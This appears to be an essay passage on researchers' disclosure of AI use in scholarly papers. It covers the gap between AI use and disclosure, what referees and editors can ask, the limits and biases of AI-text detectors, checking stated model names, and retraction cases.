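Some studies report a much wider gap between AI use and disclosure. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* discusses one that reported AI text in 90% of the orthopaedic articles it examined and disclosure in 1%. The paper suggests that an oversensitive detector and inconsistent rules contributed to the gap, and that deliberate rule-breaking alone is unlikely to explain it.

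Surveys are even harder to compare with disclosures. Cokyasar cites one from August 2025 in which 84% of 2,430 researchers said they used AI tools in their work. A researcher who had used a chatbot only once, to plan a lecture, could say yes but would have nothing to disclose in a paper.

Not every undisclosed use breaks a rule. Many journals exempt grammar correction, and He and Bu can't distinguish it from drafting. They describe authors who hesitate to disclose as cautious. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, would call their silence "a lie", as quoted in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. That seems too harsh for someone who had a model correct punctuation and thought it didn't count, but it is fair for someone who had a model write the discussion section and then denied using one.

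The medical education study cites a *Nature* survey of about 5,000 researchers. Among those in mid-career, 17% said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they had not but would be willing to.

### What the statements leave out

Many authors who disclose AI use don't name the product. According to the news summary of the BMJ study, 31.4% of disclosures (about 450 manuscripts) identified no specific tool. This was less common in the medical education journals, where 4 of the 51 statements named no tool.

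None of these studies reports how many authors named an exact model. Perlis and colleagues list ChatGPT, which is a product rather than a model, as the most common "AI model", in 62.9% of the manuscripts that disclosed AI use. The statements in medical education averaged 43 words and mostly used general verbs such as "improve" and "enhance".

Authors may leave out the model because many readers don't ask for it. Fewer than half of the computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed wanted a disclosure to name the specific model. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest this is because a few commercial models dominate and have roughly equal abilities. They built their disclosure template from the details that more than half of respondents wanted, so it has no field for the model's name.

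That template would be reasonable for disclosures that concern only the writing, as most do. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports a manual review of 150 disclosure statements, in which 71% reported help with preparing the manuscript. But 9% described AI as a scientific instrument, for example to classify data, or as an object of study. For those papers, the template would omit the detail that someone repeating the work needs first.

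### What referees and editors can ask

A referee has no power to investigate but can ask questions that an honest author will find easy to answer. If a paper says that "AI" labelled the data, the referee can ask which model did it, when, with what prompt, and how often its labels agreed with a person's. These are ordinary questions about methods, so the referee can ask them without accusing anyone.

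If a referee suspects that a paper is missing an AI statement, it helps to report a specific problem to the editor, such as a reference that doesn't exist or a proof that stops making sense halfway. The referee can leave the question of AI to the editor. A comment such as "This reads like ChatGPT" gives the editor very little to act on, and the author has no way to disprove it.

Editors can do more, because they can hold back a paper until the authors reply. The simplest step is to return an incomplete statement before sending the paper to referees. Editors interviewed by Lingard and colleagues often found basic details missing or in the wrong place, and one called the disclosures "a little messy". A submission form that didn't accept "AI tools" as the name of a tool would have prevented most of the BMJ journals' 450 omissions without taking up any editor's time.

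An editor can also ask for logs, which Elsevier already tells its authors to keep. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* proposes that every author, not only the corresponding one, sign an itemized list of possible AI uses at submission.

Finally, an editor can ask the authors to explain their work. *When disclosure rules are not enough* argues that a disclosure records how people used a model but doesn't show whether they can understand, justify and defend the resulting claims. An interview like those *Planetary Research* may hold would test that. It wouldn't show which model they used, though, since someone can understand a proof and still misremember which model suggested it.

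### What AI-text detectors can and cannot show

The best evidence for detectors comes from the AACR study. Evanko and Di Natale first tested their detector on manuscripts submitted before ChatGPT existed, when almost nobody could have used a tool like it. The detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.22%. At that rate, only about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be false alarms, or roughly one in a hundred.

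Other detectors do worse. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles in *JAMA Network Open* as of March 2025, up from between 0 and 2.2% in the months before generative AI became popular. If the false positive rate was still 2.2%, about a fifth of the flagged articles could be false alarms. The detector also flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used an LLM. Some of the papers it missed may have contained too little AI text to reach the study's 10% threshold.

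False positive rates may also have risen since they could last be measured cleanly. Inooka and colleagues found that words associated with AI became more common each year in the eye journal's articles without a disclosure. Some of those authors presumably used AI without disclosing it, but others may have picked up the vocabulary from their reading. A test on manuscripts from 2021 can't show how often a detector would wrongly flag people who now write a little like a model.

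Even a correct result from a detector doesn't show that an author broke a rule. Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish text that a model had written from text that it had translated or edited, and journals often treat these uses differently. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* had more encouraging results. It tested several tools on texts ranging from lightly edited to entirely generated, and all except Grammarly's could detect increasing AI use. It tentatively suggests that editors look more closely at papers with a score above 40% and talk to the authors. This is a sensible use of a score because it prompts a conversation without settling whether the author broke a rule.

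Detectors pose the greatest risk to authors who write in a second language. Cokyasar cites earlier research in which detectors often misjudged such authors' prose. In the AACR study, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have AI text detected. Bias can't explain much of that difference, since the detector made few errors on older manuscripts, and authors in other countries probably do use AI more. But a journal that investigated every flagged paper would still mostly question people who had wanted help with their English.

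*When disclosure rules are not enough* describes another drawback, which it calls a "style tax". Authors may simplify their grammar and flatten their prose to avoid being flagged by a detector. The paper favors evidence of how people worked, such as a documented workflow, over a probability score for the finished text. Cwik likewise cites research on editorial policies which warns against basing a misconduct decision on detectors alone.

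A more basic limitation is that detectors examine only the prose. An author could have a model label 50,000 documents, describe the results in their own words, and receive a score of zero.

Publishers also use narrower tools, such as one Springer Nature built to find AI-generated nonsense. The company gave it to the publishers' association STM for others to use, according to *Springer Nature donates its unique AI tool that identifies problematic text* (2025). Nonsense is easier to detect than AI text in general, and an editor who finds it can reject the paper without proving that AI wrote it.

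### Catching a missing or false model name

An editor can easily see when a disclosure doesn't name a model. If there is no disclosure, the editor first has to establish that the authors used AI, and a detector can at best suggest that they did.

Some wrong names are easy to catch because no such model exists. One statement in the medical education study names "Chat-GPT 3", although ChatGPT started with GPT-3.5. He and Bu's own declaration is unusually detailed, but it lists "Claude 3.8 Sonnet", and Anthropic went from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 without releasing a 3.8. The error is almost certainly a slip, and it matters little because they used that model for audits and logic checks. But they thank three anonymous reviewers, so a nonexistent model can get past careful readers. Software could check every name against a list of released models, much as it already checks references.

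Editors can find other errors by checking dates. If an author reports using GPT-6 Astra in a month before its release, either the model or the month is wrong.

A plausible false name is much harder to catch. If an author used GPT-5.6 Sol but wrote "GPT-6 Astra", nothing in the paper would look odd. None of the detector studies described above tried to identify the model. Vocabulary is a poor guide to which model was used because it changes quickly. Cokyasar found that between the first and second halves of 2025, "crucial" became 21% less common in engineering abstracts and "robust" 32% more common. Authors also edit what a model gives them, and may pass the same paragraph through two or three models.

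Repeating the work only sometimes helps an editor check which model was used. If the authors ran an open-weight model and published the exact file, settings and prompts, an editor could have someone relabel a sample and should get nearly the same labels. If the model was closed, two candidates might give the same labels to 95% of the documents, so a close match wouldn't show which one the authors had used.

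The only good evidence of which model was used is a record made at the time, such as saved outputs that include the model's identifier. Authors could forge such a record, but probably few would have a reason to, such as hiding a tie to a company or use of a model that broke the company's terms. A wrong name will far more often be an honest mistake, and asking the authors to check their logs is enough to correct it.

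### Corrections, retractions and two cases

An editor who finds undisclosed AI use before publication can ask for a statement or reject the paper. After publication, the journal can publish a correction, retract the paper or inform the authors' employer. ICMJE allows editors to treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances, though they may not do so often. At SODA 2027, Kretschmer saw few authors disciplined.

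In 2023, a reader noticed the words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, in a mathematical paper in the journal *Physica Scripta*. The authors confirmed that they had used ChatGPT to help draft the manuscript, and the publisher decided to retract the paper because they had not declared it. They were caught because they had carelessly copied the label into their text. A detector could not have provided better evidence, but a more careful author would not have left the label in.

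In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* retracted a review article within days of publishing it, after readers ridiculed its figures. One showed a rat with impossible anatomy and meaningless labels. The authors had disclosed that they made the images with Midjourney, an image generator. A disclosure helps an editor mainly by prompting closer scrutiny, and this one could have led someone to look harder at the figures before publication.

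Such swift action is unusual. R&D World describes a study that found invented references in about 2,800 of 2.5 million biomedical papers. Journals had retracted or corrected only about 45 of these papers (1.6%), none of them over the invented references. Journals probably act on undisclosed AI use even less often, because it is very hard to prove, whereas anyone can prove in a few minutes that a reference doesn't exist. Glynn would like publishers to retract papers more promptly when the AI use is clearly improper.

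Retraction is the right response when readers can no longer trust the findings, for example because a model invented the data. It would be a poor response to an undisclosed grammar check, since it would remove sound results over an omission that misled nobody about them. If a paper doesn't name a model that produced evidence, the journal should publish a correction. One sentence is enough if an author can still identify the model.
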